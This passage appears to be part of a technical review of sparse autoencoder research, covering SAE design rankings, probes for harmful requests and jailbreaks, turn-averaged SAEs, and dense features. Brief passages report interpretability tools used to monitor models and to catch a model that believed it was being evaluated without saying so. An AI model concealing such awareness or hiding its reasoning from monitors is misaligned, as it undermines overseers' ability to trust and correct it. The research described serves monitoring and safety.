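The ranking of the new designs is much less stable. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of DeepMind's test model, TopK SAEs had better fidelity than JumpReLU SAEs when L0 was below 100, and Gated SAEs ranked below both. DeepMind had found JumpReLU equal to or slightly better than TopK. Most of the differences in fidelity faded between L0 values of 100 and 500. The ranking on fidelity also did not predict the rankings on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were only average on fidelity but had the best scores on five of the eight measures. Their advantage on the gender test did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much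 smaller model, so these results may depend on the model too.

L0, the number of active features, may be a poor guide to how simple an SAE's description is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's share of the total feature strength on a token. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, strength was more concentrated in a few features at lower L0 in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size. A lower L0 could therefore partly reflect the loss of minor features and the strengthening of major ones, without any finer division of the model's concepts.

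*SAEBench* mostly compares SAEs with one another. DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs were better than simpler tools, and Smith and colleagues reported mostly negative results in 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests from the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. The harder test used datasets and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from training.

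The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the real activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

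Smith and colleagues found the SAEs useful only for spotting accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. Even this advantage is doubtful, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods when they looked for such flaws in datasets. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat baselines in difficult conditions, and that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. The two studies are not fully independent, since Neel Nanda and Rajamanoharan, Conmy's co-author on the Gated SAE, worked on both.

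Researchers disagree about how much this counts against SAEs. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed that such experiments test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. If so, an SAE could be working as intended, while the linear probe succeeds by mixing many concepts. Even then, the probe is the better tool for detecting harmful requests.

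DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing its own results and similar negative findings elsewhere. It advised others to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on making AI safe.

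### SAEs at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic kept using SAEs, mainly to investigate model behaviour. According to Anthropic's update for June 2026, researchers typically find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and then look for important features active in them. Some of these features relate to distress or to the model's awareness of being evaluated. The researchers can then monitor other transcripts for the same features or trace how the features affect the output.

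This work has two practical problems. An SAE produces a separate set of features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands of activations to read. Many of these features concern syntax or particular words, not safety. To address these problems, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working through the Anthropic Fellows Program, averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average. For a reply of 500 tokens and an L0 of 100, an ordinary SAE gives 50,000 feature activations and a turn-averaged SAE gives 100.

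They tested the turn-averaged SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one conversation, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a strong feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Averaging makes a transcript easier to survey, and a Claude model that compared the two kinds of features on many turns preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. But averaging also loses some detail. When the Claude model had to pick out the right turn from ten using the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often record specific words.

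SAEs also had newer competitors within Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Kantamneni had earlier led the critical study of SAE probes.

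Researchers originally trained SAEs because single neurons mix several meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026) re-examined single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and found that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

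In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts and now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another was the need to explain actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

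## Features that fire on many tokens

In the June note, TopK SAEs tended to have more dense features than Gated SAEs, but this result did not show what those features are. They could be a fault of SAE training, or they could reflect something a language model represents on a large share of tokens. Researchers can train an SAE to have no dense features, but this is an improvement only if the features were meaningless.

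Dense features are hard to interpret, and they can lower an SAE's loss without representing any concept. Suppose an SAE has an L0 penalty of λ = 0.04 per active feature, and using a certain direction cuts the squared error by 0.05 on half of all tokens. A feature with that direction lowers the total loss by 0.01 on each of those tokens, so training favours it even if those tokens have nothing in common.

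### The tanh penalty

Anthropic had already run into this problem by February 2024, when it described an attempt to fix shrinkage with a tanh penalty, the kind it later used in its January 2025 recipe. At equal L0, SAEs with this penalty preserved more of the language model's performance than standard ones, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a larger number of dense features, the densest of which fired on more than 10% of tokens.

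The team varied the penalty's two parameters over a wide range and tried small changes to the SAE's architecture, but nothing fixed the problem. One theory was that L1 prevents dense features by penalising activations for being strong, which tanh barely does. If the simplest form of this theory were right, a large enough tanh penalty would also have eliminated dense features. It did not, and the team set the approach aside.

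By August 2024, Anthropic no longer saw this problem. SAEs with a tanh penalty now had about as many dense features as the other new designs, and these were about as interpretable. Anthropic's best guess was that the training changes it had published in April were responsible, but it ran no experiments to isolate the cause. If that guess is right, poor training caused at least some of the earlier dense features. Dense features remained in every design, and those need another explanation.

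### DeepMind's counts

In the July 2024 experiments of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, though the sparsest SAEs of every design had almost none. With a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had considerably more such features than JumpReLU SAEs when L0 was high. Gated SAEs therefore have many features that fire on over 1% of tokens, but few that fire on over 10%.

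The researchers expected that changing JumpReLU's loss could remove its dense features, though it might then lose its lead in fidelity. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that an L1 penalty would remove the dense features, but they had not checked. They did know that the penalty worsened the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

### Penalising frequency

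In 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested a more direct remedy. They started from the fact that L0 is the sum of the features' firing frequencies. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 features that each fire on one token in a thousand. An L0 penalty therefore limits the average frequency but not how unequal the frequencies are. The same is true of TopK, which fixes the sum at k.

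Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of each frequency, so that a feature that fires on a fraction pᵢ of tokens contributes

λpᵢ(1 + pᵢ/c)

where c sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With c = 0.1, the penalty on a feature that fires on one token in a thousand rises by only 1%. The penalty on a feature that fires on half of all tokens becomes six times as large.

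The SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most dense features and barely changed the distribution of the rest. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty at the same sparsity, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. JumpReLU therefore kept most of its fidelity without most of its dense features, which is evidence against the stronger form of the 2024 worry.

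The effect on interpretability was less clear. The automated scores showed no consistent pattern when every feature counted equally. When the researchers weighted features by how often they fired, the new SAEs tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, but Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. The weighted scores of the new SAEs rose with L0 beyond a certain point, while those of the other designs generally fell. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

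They also doubted whether removing dense features was the right aim. The penalty might just split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. In the example with c = 0.1, replacing one feature that fires on 50% of tokens with ten that each fire on a different 5% leaves L0 unchanged and cuts the penalty by three quarters. Smith and colleagues suggested something similar could be happening in Gated SAEs, which would fit the counts at 1%.

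DeepMind adopted a version of the penalty anyway. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind kept the main penalty on L0 and added a second one on high-frequency features. An aggressive version of the second penalty eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that all the models in the collection had a frequency penalty, and that training also used a version of the Matryoshka method.

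These two choices may conflict. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* recommends Matryoshka SAEs for finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech, which feature absorption tends to break up in standard SAEs. Nouns make up well over a tenth of ordinary English text, so a clean noun feature would be dense, and a frequency penalty would discourage it.

Among the remaining features of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found that the more frequent ones were slightly less interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, where almost no feature in a high-frequency band was clearly interpretable. But a feature being hard to name is weak evidence that it represents nothing.

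DeepMind's section on the penalty also appeared as a separate post, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, where a commenter raised this objection. Dense features might be the axes of a space that the model uses on most tokens, or of a common concept that needs several dimensions. Splitting them up could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model. The DeepMind researchers agreed that this was plausible and called their method a proof of concept. One of them argued that an ad hoc training method is fine if the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The commenter replied that automated interpretability scores do not reliably measure that.

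### Concepts with more than one dimension

An SAE gives each feature one direction and one strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some concepts need at least two numbers. Their main example is the days of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model, the activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order. An idealised version of this circle gives each day the coordinates

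(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday.

Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could count as two features, because a place's latitude may reveal little about its longitude. The two coordinates of a point on the circle depend on each other, since if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

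An SAE could describe the circle with four features, one for each end of each axis, since feature strengths can't be negative. The feature for the positive first axis would have strength 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and zero on the other four days. Someone reading its activations might mistake it for a badly trained Monday feature, although it records one coordinate exactly. Most days would also need two active features. A sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE is more likely to learn many features that each cover a small part of the circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed together.

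The days of the week are too rare in text to produce dense features. But if a model tracked something with several dimensions on every token, features along its axes would fire very often and could look meaningless individually. A frequency penalty would push the SAE towards splitting that multidimensional representation into smaller pieces.

The weekday circle affects the models' behaviour. On 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then replaced the circular part of the starting day's activation with the point for another day, and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind, so it is unclear how common they are.

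*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days on the circle have any meaning in a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

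These results weaken the weekday example as an objection to splitting. If the model has seven weekday states, seven separate features could describe them fairly well, although the features' directions would still need to show which days are neighbours. The results do not refute the earlier ones, because the definition of an irreducible feature does not require a continuous circle.

### What dense features represent

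The best evidence that dense features reflect something in the model comes from a retraining experiment. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) started with an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the space spanned by its dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary features. The new SAE had far fewer dense features than the original, while the control SAE still had many. The result held for two dictionary sizes, and in a separate test, longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

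Dense features therefore probably come from something in the activations, not from SAE training alone. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses whatever in the activations produces them, because any direction in which activations vary a lot on most tokens could give the same result.

Sun and colleagues also found that most dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This would be expected, because a feature's strength cannot be negative. If a model stores a quantity that is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the other half, an SAE needs one feature for each sign, and each could fire on up to half of all tokens. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense space but divide it into different features. In such cases, it would be better to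 interpret the space as a whole than to label its features one by one.

Sun and colleagues examined the dense features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B to find out what they do. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or document. It makes sense for a model to represent this on every token, since it helps predict full stops, for example. Others, in the early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the".

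At layer 25, a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the probability that the next token begins with a particular letter. The feature for R is active on 16% of tokens. A rater looking for what those tokens have in common would probably call it meaningless, because it affects the prediction of the next token. This is another reason to be careful with ratings like those in the June note, if those were based on the text where a feature fires.

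Another 40% of the dense features at that layer lie partly in directions that have little direct influence on which token the model predicts. Removing one such direction changed how spread out the model's predictions were, which suggests that this direction helps control the model's confidence. Removing some of the others had almost no effect, so their role is unknown.

The most unusual group, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning with the document. The same pair of opposite features separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Strengthening one feature often steered the model towards the subject it had marked in the same text. For the pairs where this worked best, a language model used as a judge could not match the new text to either feature in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same document,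 and in 53% to 80% when given examples from other documents. The features may track the current topic, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out a fixed, general meaning that nobody has recognised.

They explained fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. If so, the view that dense features result from faulty training is partly right. Rajamanoharan worked on both this paper and DeepMind's frequency penalty. The two are compatible if only some dense features are real.

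Anthropic reached a similar result in April 2025 with a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Brian Chen and Josh Batson looked at its ten densest features and found plausible interpretations for six. Several concerned basic properties of text, such as commas, newlines and places where a sentence could end. Chen and Batson were surprised to find such features, because a dictionary that large has room to split them into rarer ones. They suspected that all ten had some interpretable role. The evidence for this is modest, because the team's own researchers made the six interpretations without a blind test.

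These dense features did not form opposite pairs. Chen and Batson saw no reason to expect such pairs, since a transcoder's features describe the changes a layer makes, while an SAE's describe what an activation contains. Allowing negative strengths may be a simpler remedy for SAEs than penalising frequency. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which Hugging Face's *Daily Papers* listed in June 2026, proposes a Gated SAE in which one feature can represent both ends of a scale, such as pressure that is too high or too low. Such a feature could replace an opposite pair, but it would be denser than either member of the pair because it would fire on every token where either did.
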